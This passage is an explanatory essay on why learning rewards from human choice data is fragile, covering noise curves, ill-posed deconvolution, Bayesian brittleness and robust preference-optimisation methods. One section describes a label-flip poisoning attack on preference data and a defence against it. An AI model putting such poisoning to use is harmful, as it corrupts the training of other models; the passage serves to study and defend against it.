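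For choice data, that proviso separates learning to predict choices from converting the predicted probabilities into rewards. The first task is robust in this sense, because contaminating 1% of the data need not distort the predicted probabilities by much more than 1%, apart from ordinary sampling error. The conversion is the risky step, because a small difference in probability can become a large difference in reward.

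The theory is less complete for other measures of error. Chen, Gao and Ren give an example of estimating a whole curve, where the error is the largest gap between the true and estimated curves. For curves of one standard degree of smoothness, contamination contributes an error proportional to ε^(2/3). With 1% contamination, this is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, before constant factors. A single estimator still achieves the best rate both with and without contamination, but it requires the fraction of contaminated data as an input. Chen, Gao and Ren leave the general case open.

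### Why the same comparisons are often best for both

If changing the true quantity visibly changes the data, the quantity can be estimated accurately, and contamination can't easily make one value look like another. In a single Bradley-Terry comparison with a fixed noise scale, the estimated reward difference has the smallest sampling error, and is least affected by a shift in the observed share, when choices are evenly split. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 multiplies the sampling error by 5 and the effect of the same shift by 25.

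A developer who can decide which gaps to measure directly doesn't face a trade-off under the plain distance, because comparisons between similar options are both the most efficient and the most robust. For the ranking, efficiency and robustness also go together, but both are highest for comparisons between very different options, whose order is the hardest to reverse.

### How much noise is best for one comparison?

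A conflict could still arise if the gap is fixed and only the noise can change. The following calculation is original and uses only the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the true gap is r, and a researcher can make choices more or less noisy, perhaps by giving people more or less time, and knows the resulting noise scale s. Let x = r/s, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). As a fraction of the true gap, the two errors are

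- δ / (x · p(1 − p)) from a small shift of δ in the share, and
- 1 / (x · √(n · p(1 − p))) from sampling.

Setting the derivative of each error to zero gives x(2p − 1) = 1 for the first and x(2p − 1) = 2 for the second. The first error is therefore smallest at x = 1.54, where p is about 0.82, and the second at x = 2.40, where p is about 0.92.

| Noise scale, as a multiple of the gap | Share choosing the better option | Relative error from a shift of δ | Relative sampling error |
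|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 40 δ | 20/√n |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 δ | 2.3/√n |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 4.5 δ | 1.7/√n |
| 0.42 | 0.92 | 5.5 δ | 1.5/√n |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 30 δ | 2.5/√n |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 2,200 δ | 15/√n |

Learning and robustness conflict only when the share is between about 0.82 and 0.92. In that range, moving from the noise scale that minimizes sampling error to the one that minimizes sensitivity to a shift cuts the sensitivity by about 18% and raises the sampling error by about 13%. Outside it, changing the noise in the right direction reduces both. Both grow without limit as the noise approaches zero or overwhelms the choice, but as it approaches zero, sensitivity to a shift grows much faster than sampling error.

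At the noise scale that is best for sampling, a shift of one percentage point causes an error of about 5.5%. Sampling error falls to the same size after about 760 choices. After that, the shift is the larger source of error, so reducing it helps more than collecting further choices.

These figures assume that the shift is the same at every noise scale, which may not be true of real departures. If people answer 10% of questions at random, the share moves towards 50% by an amount that grows with its distance from 50%. A learner that ignores this underestimates the gap by 19% at the noise scale that minimises sampling error. At the noisier setting where s equals the gap, it underestimates by only 11%, but the sampling error is about 50% higher. Adding more noise lowers the systematic error towards 10%, while the sampling error grows without limit. Efficiency and robustness therefore conflict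 over a wide range of noise scales for this kind of departure, although a learner that estimated the proportion of random answers could avoid much of the systematic error.

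## What happens when a smoothing process has to be undone?

So far the learner has mostly needed to estimate a few numbers, such as one reward gap for each pair of lunches. To learn how tastes vary across a population, it has to recover a curve. Noise in people's choices blurs that curve, and undoing the blur can multiply small errors by hundreds or even millions.

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and the solution changes continuously with the data. Working back from an effect to its cause is an *inverse problem*. Such problems typically violate at least one of these conditions, as Sullivan (2017) notes in *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*. Sharpening a blurred photograph is an example. Blurring turns fine black and white stripes into almost uniform grey, so a program that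 restores the stripes has to magnify very faint differences in brightness, and it magnifies specks of dust just as much.

### From tastes to sales

Suppose the lunch counter varies the price of soup and records the share of customers who buy it at each price. Each customer comes only once. A customer's *taste* is how much more, in dollars, she values soup than a sandwich. If soup costs x dollars more than the sandwich, her reward gap is her taste minus x. She chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale s of $1. The learner must estimate the *density* of tastes, a curve whose area over any range is the share of customers with tastes in that range.

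Without noise this would be easy. Each customer would buy soup exactly when her taste exceeded x, so the drop in sales as the extra price rose from $1.00 to $1.10 would be the share of customers with tastes between those two amounts. The steepness of the sales curve at x would equal the density of tastes at x.

With noise, customers whose tastes are well above or below x also respond to the price. The steepness is now the average of p(1 − p)/s over all customers, where p is each customer's probability of buying soup at that price. This is a weighted average of the density around x, with half the weight on tastes more than $1.10 from x.

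Any of Hadamard's conditions can fail here. Suppose all customers have the same taste and a noise scale of 1. If the learner doesn't know the noise scale, the solution isn't unique, because noiseless customers with varied tastes could produce the same sales curve. If the learner assumes a noise scale of 0.9, it attributes the remaining variation to tastes and infers a standard deviation of $0.79, although tastes don't vary. If it assumes 1.1, no solution exists, because sales respond to price more sharply than they could with that much noise.

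### Ripples that disappear

Even with the right noise scale, the solution can be unstable. Suppose the density of tastes has a ripple in it, a regular wave of peaks and troughs. Averaging over nearby tastes mixes the peaks with the troughs, and the closer together they are, the more they cancel. For logistic noise, a ripple of angular frequency w keeps only a fraction

πsw / sinh(πsw)

of its height, where sinh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2. To recover the ripple, the learner has to divide by this fraction, which multiplies any error in the measured steepness at that frequency.

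| Frequency w | Distance between peaks | Height that remains, s = 1 | Error multiplied by, s = 1 | Error multiplied by, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.28 | 27% | 3.7 | 43 |
| 2 | $3.14 | 2.3% | 43 | 11,400 |
| 3 | $2.09 | 0.15% | 660 | 4.1 million |

Suppose tastes in an even population follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $3. In a clustered population, the density is that bell curve multiplied by 1 + cos(3t), where t is the taste, so tastes bunch together every $2.09 with almost nobody in between. With s = 1, the share of customers who buy soup differs between these populations by at most 0.011 percentage points at any price. At a single price, the learner would need about 19 million customers to get the typical sampling error that low.

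A slight misspecification has the same effect. If the even population deviated from the logistic formula by an average of 0.011 percentage points, in a pattern that varied with price, its sales curve could exactly match the clustered population's.

Both populations buy the same amount of soup at every price to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference between them does not matter for predicting sales, but it does matter for working out who is affected by a price. If the extra charge for soup rises from $0.80 to $1.30, soup stops being worth its price for 6.2% of the even population but only 0.6% of the clustered one. *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (2022) gives this kind of question as a reason for wanting the whole distribution of tastes, which shows how gains and losses from a price change differ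 between individuals.

### Smoother noise is harder to undo

Suppose the counter instead asked each customer for the largest extra amount she would pay for soup that day. Her answer would be her taste plus her noise. Recovering the density of tastes from such answers is called *deconvolution*. Fan (1991), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, showed that when the noise distribution is known, the smoother it is, the more slowly the best possible estimate improves with more data.

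The table compares three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation, $1.81. Laplace noise is the roughest because its density has a sharp corner at the peak.

| Frequency w | Laplace: error multiplied by | Logistic: error multiplied by | Normal: error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 43 | 720 |
| 3 | 16 | 660 | 2.7 million |

For rough noise, the error shrinks as a power of the sample size n. *Minimax rates of convergence for Wasserstein deconvolution with supersmooth errors* (2013) measures error by how far tastes would have to move, on average, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With Laplace noise, a standard method's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/7), so 128 times as much data halves the upper bound on the error.

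For very smooth noise, the error shrinks only like a power of the logarithm of n. *Adaptive Posterior Convergence Rates in Bayesian Density Deconvolution with Supersmooth Errors* (2013) gives the best possible rate as

(ln n)^(−η/β)

where η measures the smoothness of the density of tastes and β that of the noise. Logistic noise has a β of 1 and normal noise has a β of 2. If η is 1, halving the error with logistic noise means squaring the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million. Halving it again takes a trillion. With normal noise, even the first halving takes a trillion.

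Choices can't provide more information about customers' tastes than the exact sum of taste and noise would, because each choice shows only whether that sum was above or below the price difference on that day.

These slow rates assume that the density of tastes has only limited smoothness. If it is very smooth too, it has little fine detail for the smoothing to remove, so *Rates of convergence for nonparametric deconvolution* considers very smooth densities as a way to avoid the problem. The even population is an example, but the learner would have to know in advance that the population wasn't clustered.

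### What economists can recover

The Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model with varying tastes is one of economists' most common models of choice, and they call it the *mixed logit*. Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 that, under certain conditions, unlimited data determine the distribution of tastes without any assumption about its shape. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) adds that identification is "necessarily irregular" for quantities such as the median taste or the share of customers with tastes below $1. No well-behaved estimate of these quantities has an error that shrinks as fast as 1/√n, the rate for a single reward gap. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) extends this result to larger models, because a quantity that is irregular in a simple model stays irregular in any model that contains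 it.

*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) does not assume logistic noise. In its model, a person gives each characteristic of an option a weight and chooses by the sign of the total, with her noise counted as one of the weights. The share who choose an option is then the share of people whose weights lie in one half of a sphere. Recovering the distribution of weights from these shares multiplies errors by about T^(d/2), where d is the number of weights and T is the highest frequency the researcher tries to recover. Doubling T therefore multiplies the errors by 4 when there are 4 weights and by 32 when there are 10.

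This growth is much slower than the exponential growth for logistic noise because the method never separates stable tastes from noise. At the lunch counter, it would recover the distribution of taste plus noise, which only requires measuring the steepness of the sales curve. That distribution is useful for describing demand, but it doesn't show customers' stable tastes.

### How close this comes to the strong claim

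In this problem, the strong form of the fragility claim is true if one measures error by the height of the density and allows tastes to have any density. If a ripple of fixed height is added to the density, its effect on every share of choices shrinks to zero as the ripple gets finer, whatever the link function, but the error in the density stays the same size. No choice model can therefore keep errors in the density small for every population.

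This includes the noiseless model, though it fails much less badly. Without noise, the soup shares of the even and clustered populations would differ by up to 4.4 percentage points instead of 0.011, so the learner could tell them apart with far less data and tolerate a much larger departure from its model. Smoothness causes most of the fragility here without helping the learner in return, since it also makes the distribution harder to learn.

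The strong form is no longer literally true if we assume that tastes lie in a bounded range and measure error by how far they would have to move to turn one population into another. By this measure, the even and clustered populations are only $0.21 apart, and populations with finer ripples are closer still. The earlier compactness argument then shows that small enough departures cause only small errors. With logistic noise, though, the largest departure that keeps the error within ε dollars shrinks roughly like exp(−2/ε) as ε shrinks. Guaranteeing an error of at most $0.10 requires shares accurate to within a few parts in a billion, before constant factors, so the guarantee is hardly better than none in practice.

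### What regularisation gives up

*Regularisation* replaces an unstable problem with a slightly different one that is stable. *Practical Tikhonov Regularized Estimators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces for Statistical Inverse Problems* (Hable, 2013) describes the two most common methods. A *spectral cut-off* recovers ripples up to some frequency and sets all finer ones to zero. *Tikhonov regularisation* chooses the curve that minimises the squared misfit to the data plus λ times the squared size of the curve.

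If smoothing leaves a ripple with a fraction D of its height, exact inversion multiplies what remains by 1/D, while Tikhonov regularisation multiplies it by D/(D² + λ). The results below use s = 1 and λ = 0.001.

| Frequency w | Error multiplied by, exact inversion | Error multiplied by, Tikhonov | Share of the true ripple recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 99% |
| 2 | 43 | 15 | 36% |
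| 3 | 660 | 1.5 | 0.2% |

Errors now grow by at most a factor of 16 at any frequency. But the learner recovers almost nothing of the ripple at w = 3, so its estimate shows an even population whether or not the real one is clustered. The estimate is stable because it leaves out almost all the detail that the noise removed. A smaller λ would recover more of the ripple but also magnify errors more.

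Gautier and Kitamura's method also uses a cut-off. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) tested it on simulated people whose weights formed two clusters, with the cut-off set to T = 3, as Gautier and Kitamura recommend. Many applied researchers go further and assume that tastes follow a normal distribution. They then have only a mean and a standard deviation to estimate, which is easy, but they can't discover clusters.

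If the penalty λ shrinks slowly enough as data accumulate, the estimate still approaches the true curve. Hable proves this under fairly weak conditions, including that the true curve is smooth enough to belong to the class the method searches. He also proves a rate for the prediction error, which for some common loss functions falls nearly as fast as n^(−1/4). A rate for the curve itself requires much more restrictive assumptions. If the problem is ill-posed, the estimate also loses qualitative robustness when the penalty shrinks, by the theorem from robust statistics discussed earlier.

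### Bayesian inference and the gap in the density

A penalty can also represent a belief. Sullivan explains that minimising misfit plus a penalty is closely related to giving curves with a large penalty a low probability before seeing the data. A Bayesian learner does this explicitly, starting with a *prior* that gives a probability to each possible explanation. It multiplies each probability by how probable the data would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*.

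Bayesian inference is very stable in simple cases. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) describes a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is 1/(1 + 101/1,024), or 0.91. If the "fair" coins really land heads only 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93, and an analyst who assumes they are fair and miscounts the bag as 100 coins still gets 0.91.

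The result can be very different when the data are measurements on a continuous scale. In one example, an analyst wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single measurement of 0.5. In the original model, a number θ between 0 and 1 determines the distribution. Most of the probability is near 0 when θ is close to 0, and near 1 when θ is close to 1. The analyst considers all values of θ equally likely before the measurement, and expects an average of 0.5 after it.

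The altered model differs from the original only in a narrow gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower whenever θ is below 0.999. Narrowing the gap brings the two models as close together as one likes. But the measurement fell near 0.5, and if it is precise enough to lie entirely inside the gap, only values of θ above 0.999 explain it well, so the analyst now expects an average close to 1. A similar gap for the other values of θ would give an answer close to 0.

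Hong and colleagues' construction has the same weakness, because someone has to place the gap after seeing the data. If an analyst fixed a gap of width one millionth in advance, a measurement from the original model would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of landing in it. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, reply that a worst-case analysis of priors always adapts the prior to the data, so this objection would rule out all such analyses. Their reply is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't make the worst case likely. They also concede in the 2015 paper that worst-case bounds for one fixed set of data are not the only measure of robustness.

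Fixing more features of the prior doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the analyst specifies how the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its average, the average of its square, and so on) are likely to vary. With precise enough measurements, the worst-case posterior average can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The precision needed can be extreme. For a single measurement, the explicit formula guarantees a worst case above 0.9 if the measurement is accurate to about one part in a million when k = 1, and to about 3 parts in 10^15 when k = 3. The failure may begin at coarser precision, but the formula doesn't show this.

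### Are learning and robustness antagonistic?

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are "antagonistic", and support this with a calculation. An analyst wants the probability that a quantity between 0 and 1 is at least 3/4, and assumes only that its average is expected to be 3/8. Before the analyst sees any data, the highest probability this assumption allows is 0.5. The analyst reaches it by giving equal probability to two explanations, one in which the quantity is always 3/4 and one in which it is always 0.

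They then require every explanation to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. (The two explanations need slight changes to allow for the data.) One explanation can therefore make the data at most α² times as likely as another, so the even odds can become at most α² to 1. The largest possible posterior probability is

α² / (α² + 1)

When α is 1, all explanations make the data equally likely, so the answer stays at 0.5. The method is perfectly robust, but it can't learn anything. When α is 2, the odds can reach 4 to 1 and the worst case is 0.8. When α is 10, they can reach 100 to 1 and the worst case is 0.99.

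Small tolerances also compound. If each data point's probability may differ from the reference by a factor of γ, the odds can reach γ^(2n) to 1 after n data points. With a tolerance of 1%, the worst-case probability is 0.88 after 100 data points and 0.99995 after 500.

The calculation proves that evidence can change an analyst's mind only if some explanations make it more likely than others do, and that a wrong assumption about those likelihoods can then mislead the analyst. It does not prove that learning more always makes conclusions less robust. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely with the unfair coin as with a fair one, so the analyst learns a lot from them, and the conclusion is still robust because the analyst knows the likelihoods fairly well. In the calculation, the likelihoods can vary by the full factor α, so α controls both how much the analyst can learn from the data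 and how wrong the analyst can be.

In another of their examples, one analyst rules out clustered tastes completely, while a colleague gives them a prior probability of one in a million. If tastes are in fact clustered, enough data will convince the colleague but never the analyst. This counts as a failure of robustness because a tiny change in the prior eventually has a large effect, even though the effect is that the colleague finds the right answer.

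### Stability under other distances

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that small changes to a prior or to the likelihoods cause only small changes to the posterior, under several common ways of measuring distance. One of these is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a change in the prior, the result is

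change in posterior ≤ (2/Z) × change in prior

where Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, on a scale where the best explanation scores 1.

For the bag of coins, Z is about 0.011 after ten heads, so 2/Z is about 186. Changing the prior by 0.0001 can therefore change the posterior by at most 0.019. More flips never raise 2/Z above 204, because the best explanation always has a prior probability of at least 1 in 102.

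With a continuous range of explanations, there is no such ceiling. Suppose a learner considers every share of soup choices from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the customer picks soup 73% of the time. The factor is about 18 after 100 lunches and 180 after 10,000. A change of 0.01 in the prior can then move the posterior by at most 0.18 after 100 lunches, but after 10,000 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) also prove lower bounds, and conclude that sensitivity will generally rise as the posterior becomes more concentrated.

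Sprungk's theorem is consistent with the example of the gap because it measures changes to the likelihoods differently. Owhadi and colleagues compare the whole distribution of possible data under each explanation, so a narrow gap makes little difference. Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods of the observed data. The gap lowers these by about 21 for almost every value of θ, which is a huge change by his measure. The two sides largely agree about what stability requires. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that a condition for stable inference would depend on how well the analyst knows the probability of the data, and Sprungk's distance measures errors in that probability.

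Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many outcomes, as with choices from a short menu. The departure from the model must still be small compared with the probabilities of the outcomes, and some of these are tiny when a choice is nearly certain. Suppose s = 1 and a learner thinks the gap between soup and the sandwich is equally likely to be 7 or 14. Under the model, the customer picks the sandwich about once in 1,100 lunches if the gap is 7, and once in 1.2 million if it is 14. If she picks it on the first day, the odds become about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the smaller gap. But if customers press the wrong button once in a thousand lunches, the correct odds are only about 2 to 1. Leaving out these slips changes each predicted probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it makes the learner almost certain of the smaller gap when the evidence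 only weakly favours it.

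## Can sturdier estimators or weaker assumptions about noise remove the fragility?

The slip in the last example misled the learner because its model didn't allow for slips. Researchers have tried to protect learners from such errors without collecting new kinds of data. Some limit the influence of any one comparison. Others avoid assuming a shape for the noise curve, learn the person's biases together with her reward, or restrict the rewards that the learner may report. Each method helps with some sources of error, but none removes a systematic bias, such as a habit of picking the longer answer, unless someone supplies information that the choices don't contain.

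### What one wrong label does

Suppose a reward model with s = 1 scores a good answer 5 higher than a bad one, and an annotator picks the bad one by mistake. In training, each comparison pulls the fitted gap towards its recorded winner with a force equal to the slope of the penalty. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded winner, so the force is 1 − p. The wrong label pulls with a force of 0.993 and a correct label with 0.0067, so one mistake offsets 148 correct labels.

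The table compares this penalty with three that researchers have proposed for noisy data.

| Penalty | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| −ln p | 0.0067 | 0.993 |
| −ln p, corrected for 10% wrong labels | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| 1 − p | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| −3p² + 2p³ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the correction in the second row, known as robust DPO. It assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being wrong, and replaces the usual penalty with

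((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the usual penalty for the recorded label and L′ is the penalty for the opposite label. A wrong label still pulls hard, but correct labels now pull about 20 times harder than before. The two balance when there are 8.5 correct-looking labels for each wrong-looking one, which is what a true gap of 5 produces when 10% of labels are wrong.

Including a label error rate in the model corrects a noise curve with one known defect, but it makes saturation worse. For the annotator who answers 10% of questions at random, the random answers make 5% of the labels wrong. With a true gap of 5, the better answer wins 94.4% of the time. A learner that assumes a 5% error rate infers the correct gap. It infers 4.0 if it assumes 4% and 6.8 if it assumes 5.5%, and no finite gap fits if it assumes 6%. Even with the right rate, it needs about ten times as many comparisons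 to estimate the gap as precisely as it would with clean labels.

### Bounded penalties keep the order and lose the sizes

The penalty 1 − p needs no error rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study penalties of this kind, which they call *symmetric* because the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to a constant K. If a reward has an average penalty of R on clean labels, then reversing a share ε of them at random changes the average to

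(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK

As long as ε is below one half, the same reward has the lowest average penalty on both clean and noisy labels. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this reward ranks all options correctly if people pick the better option more often than not and the data cover every pair.

They tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With 30% of labels reversed, a model trained with the usual penalty picked the larger digit 66% of the time, compared with 81% for one trained with 1 − p. They also trained a small Llama chatbot on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels reversed. An AI judge preferred its answers to reference answers 60.7% of the time with the symmetric penalty and 55.5% with ordinary DPO. Robust DPO scored 55.2%, although they gave it the true error rate.

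But a symmetric penalty discards the sizes of the gaps. If the lunch customer picks soup 73% of the time, the average penalty is 0.73(1 − p) + 0.27p, or 0.73 − 0.46p, where p is now the model's probability of soup. This falls until p reaches 1, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it would be if she picked soup 51% of the time. In practice, shared features and limited training keep the gaps finite, but their sizes then depend on those limits as well as on her choices.

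A symmetric penalty makes the inferred gap more fragile near indifference. If she chooses soup 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, the gap moves from 0.02 to −0.02 under the usual penalty, but from plus infinity to minus infinity under a symmetric one.

The last row shows the penalty from Hölder-DPO at its default setting. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces this method to make the penalty *redescending*, a term from robust statistics meaning that a wrong label's pull fades to zero as the model gives that label a lower probability. Under the usual penalty, the pull grows instead. At the default setting, the new penalty is also symmetric, because the penalties for a label and its opposite add up to −1. It therefore also loses the sizes of the gaps.

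Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it. GPT-4 picked the model's answers 63% of the time after training with their method, Hölder-DPO, 58% after ordinary DPO and 57% after robust DPO. Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels, but the estimate depends on a setting the user has to choose. In one test where the true share was 40%, the estimate ranged from 24% to 44%.

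The method assumes that an accurate model would give wrong labels almost no probability. This was reasonable in their sentiment experiment, because the original labels always favoured the answer with the higher score and they had removed close pairs. The assumption is often unreasonable for real people's choices. A customer who prefers soup by a gap of 1 picks the sandwich on 27% of days without making any error, and a learner that treats those days as errors will overestimate her preference for soup. When Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's public dataset, it classed about 25% of the labels as wrong. Many of these came from harmful requests where both answers gave the information, so the annotators may have disagreed about which was worse. Still, removing the suspect labels improved the chatbots with every training method they tried.

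### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for symmetric penalties requires wrong labels to be equally common for all pairs. Suppose people would pick a short, accurate answer over a long, vague one 60% of the time, but a habit of favouring length lowers this to 45%. Training with any penalty in the table then gives the long answer the higher reward, provided that any assumed error rate is below one half.

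Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested this kind of error by reversing labels based on answer length, so that shorter answers won more often. One method they tested was Dr. DPO, an earlier method that gives less weight to labels the model finds improbable. (Fujisawa and colleagues say it isn't redescending, but in the formula they print, the influence of a wrong label does fade to zero.) Once 20% or more of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. The model probably learned to prefer short answers first, so correct labels favoring long answers looked like mistakes and the method discounted them.

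Cho and colleagues propose a different way to decide which labels to trust. At each step they nudge the model in the direction that most reduces its average confidence in the current batch of labels, then give less weight to the pairs whose gaps shrink most. Their method did best under both random and length-dependent errors, but it still got worse as errors became more common, and they offer no guarantee of robustness.

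An attacker can choose to reverse the labels whose reversal does the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact, visible in the first row of the table, that the pulls of the correct and the wrong label add up to 1 at every gap. If the model's log-odds are a weighted sum of features, the damage from reversing a label therefore depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. A developer who expects at most K reversed labels can compute these differences before training and delete the K pairs with the largest ones.

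Yang and colleagues bound how much the remaining attack and the missing data can distort the training steps. The fact behind this bound also limits the damage to ordinary DPO, and their explicit bound for the trimmed data is never lower than the one for ordinary DPO. Deleting pairs is safer only if they resemble the rest, so that little information is lost. In their experiments, deletion helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the deleted pairs. Their bound on the final model also divides by the smallest value of p(1 − p) during training. At a gap of 5, this multiplies the error by about 150, so saturation remains a problem.

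### A straight line in place of the curve

Azar and colleagues' objective, which uses the probability of a preference instead of its log-odds, does address saturation. It is now known as identity preference optimisation, or IPO, and developers implement it as a squared penalty,

(x − 1/(2τ))²

where x is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the recorded winner over the loser, and τ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. For a pair of answers in which the first wins a share p of the comparisons, the best fit is x = (p − 0.5)/τ. The implied reward gap, τx, is then p − 0.5. Unanimous labels give a gap of 0.5 instead of infinity, and a slip of one percentage point moves the gap by 0.01 everywhere.

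IPO achieves this by assuming a straight-line link function. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO estimates a true gap of 2 as 0.38 and a true gap of 10 as 0.50, so a gap five times as large comes out only 1.3 times as large. IPO is stable near certainty because its estimates barely change with the small differences in probability that separate large gaps from very large ones. A small shift near indifference still reverses the order, and a bias towards long answers still becomes part of the reward.

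### Counting correct predictions

In 1975, the economist Charles Manski proposed the *maximum score estimator*, which avoids assuming any noise curve. It picks the reward that correctly predicts the most choices. Kallus (2025) explains in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that it requires only that the noise in every comparison have a median of zero. This means the person must pick the better option more than half the time, but the noise can otherwise have any shape and can vary from one comparison to the next.

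This covers random answers and uneven attention. In the earlier three-option example of uneven attention, a logistic learner put B first, although the customer wanted A most. The ranking A, B, C predicts more of her choices than any other ranking does, so the maximum score estimator gets the order right.

The estimator can also recover sizes if the options have a measurable feature such as price. Suppose the counter varies the price of soup from day to day, and one customer values soup at $2 more than a sandwich. Whatever the shape of her noise, she buys soup on most days when it costs less than $2 extra and on a minority of days when it costs more. The estimator looks for the extra charge at which her majority choice switches. It doesn't convert a share of 99% into a gap, so neither saturation nor a wrong noise curve affects it. With logistic noise and a noise scale of $1, a shift of one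 percentage point in her choices moves the estimate by only four cents. But if the menu's layout raises her chance of picking soup by three percentage points near that charge, the estimate rises by 12 cents, and more data won't correct this bias.

Halving the estimator's error takes eight times as many comparisons, instead of the four times needed when the noise curve is known. If the estimate is off by a small amount e, it predicts the option she is less likely to choose only in a share of comparisons proportional to e. Her choices in those comparisons are almost even, with a lean also proportional to e, so the expected share of correct predictions falls by only about e². After n comparisons, random variation in the measured drop is about √(e/n). The two are equal when e is about n^(−1/3), the rate that Kim and Pollard proved in 1990.

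In 1992, Joel Horowitz replaced the count with a smooth approximation that gets sharper as the data grow. If the probabilities change smoothly enough, halving the error takes 5.7 times as many comparisons, and with even smoother probabilities the factor approaches 4. (The symmetric penalty 1 − p is the same idea with a logistic approximation of fixed sharpness, which explains why it too keeps the order of the options and not the sizes of the gaps.)

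Without prices or similar features, maximum score gives only a ranking. Kallus adds that even with such features, the method generally can't determine a reward more complex than a weighted sum, because many different rewards predict the same winner in every comparison.

### Learning the noise curve along with the policy

Kallus makes a stronger assumption than Manski and gets a stronger result. The noise curve may have any rising shape, but it must be the same for every comparison. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a set distance of the reference model. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy this is, so finding it doesn't require the noise scale.

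If all comparisons share one noise curve, choice rates carry information about the sizes of the gaps in value between options, because gaps add up. In the earlier three-lunch example, B beat C 70% of the time and A beat B 96.4% of the time. Under any rising curve, A is further above B than B is above C, so B lies less than halfway up from C to A. A sure B could therefore be worth the same as a gamble with any chance of A below 50%, and C otherwise. Now add a fourth lunch, D, that beats B 70% of the time. D must be as far above B as B is above C, so how often D beats C gives the height of the curve at twice the original gap. With enough varied options, such comparisons determine the whole curve up to its scale.

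Kallus develops three methods:

- The first alternates between fitting the best rising curve for the current policy and improving the policy for that curve.
- The second estimates the curve by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar predicted gaps. Errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only through their square, so a rough estimate is enough.
- The third uses no curve. It looks for a policy whose predicted gaps are larger in the comparisons that the first answer won than in those it lost.

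He proves that the first method finds the best policy given enough data, and he gives rates for the other two. For one fairly flexible class of policies, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with the second method and about 4,000 times as much with the third. The proofs of these rates require the slope of the true curve to stay above some positive number, so these results don't remove saturation.

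In simulations, Kallus mixed two shifted logistic curves. With the largest shift, a person picks the better option 56% of the time when the gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 2. A logistic learner would take the second gap to be about 11 times as large as the first. DPO's results got worse as the shift grew, while the second method did best throughout. He then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated preferences from a reward model. His methods again held up better than DPO when the assumed curve was wrong, but the first two methods were unstable. He ran each setting only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

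The theorems assume that the learner can express the best policy, and Kallus states that they do not cover the case where it can't. Each method would then approach the policy that best fits the choices by its own criterion. The three methods might lead to different policies, and a policy that fits the choices well might still earn a low reward. The theorems also don't cover noise that varies between comparisons, as it does when attention is uneven. They don't cover biases either. If all annotators favour length, the learned reward will too, whatever the shape of the curve.

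### Recovering utility with a limit on steepness

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) also does without a noise curve and allows the noise to differ almost arbitrarily from pair to pair. It considers choices between bundles of goods. To find a bundle's utility, it takes an equally good bundle with the same amount of every good and uses that amount. If four ladles of soup and one slice of bread are as good to the customer as two ladles and two slices, the first bundle has a utility of 2. Like Manski, Chambers and his coauthors choose the utility function that agrees with the most choices.

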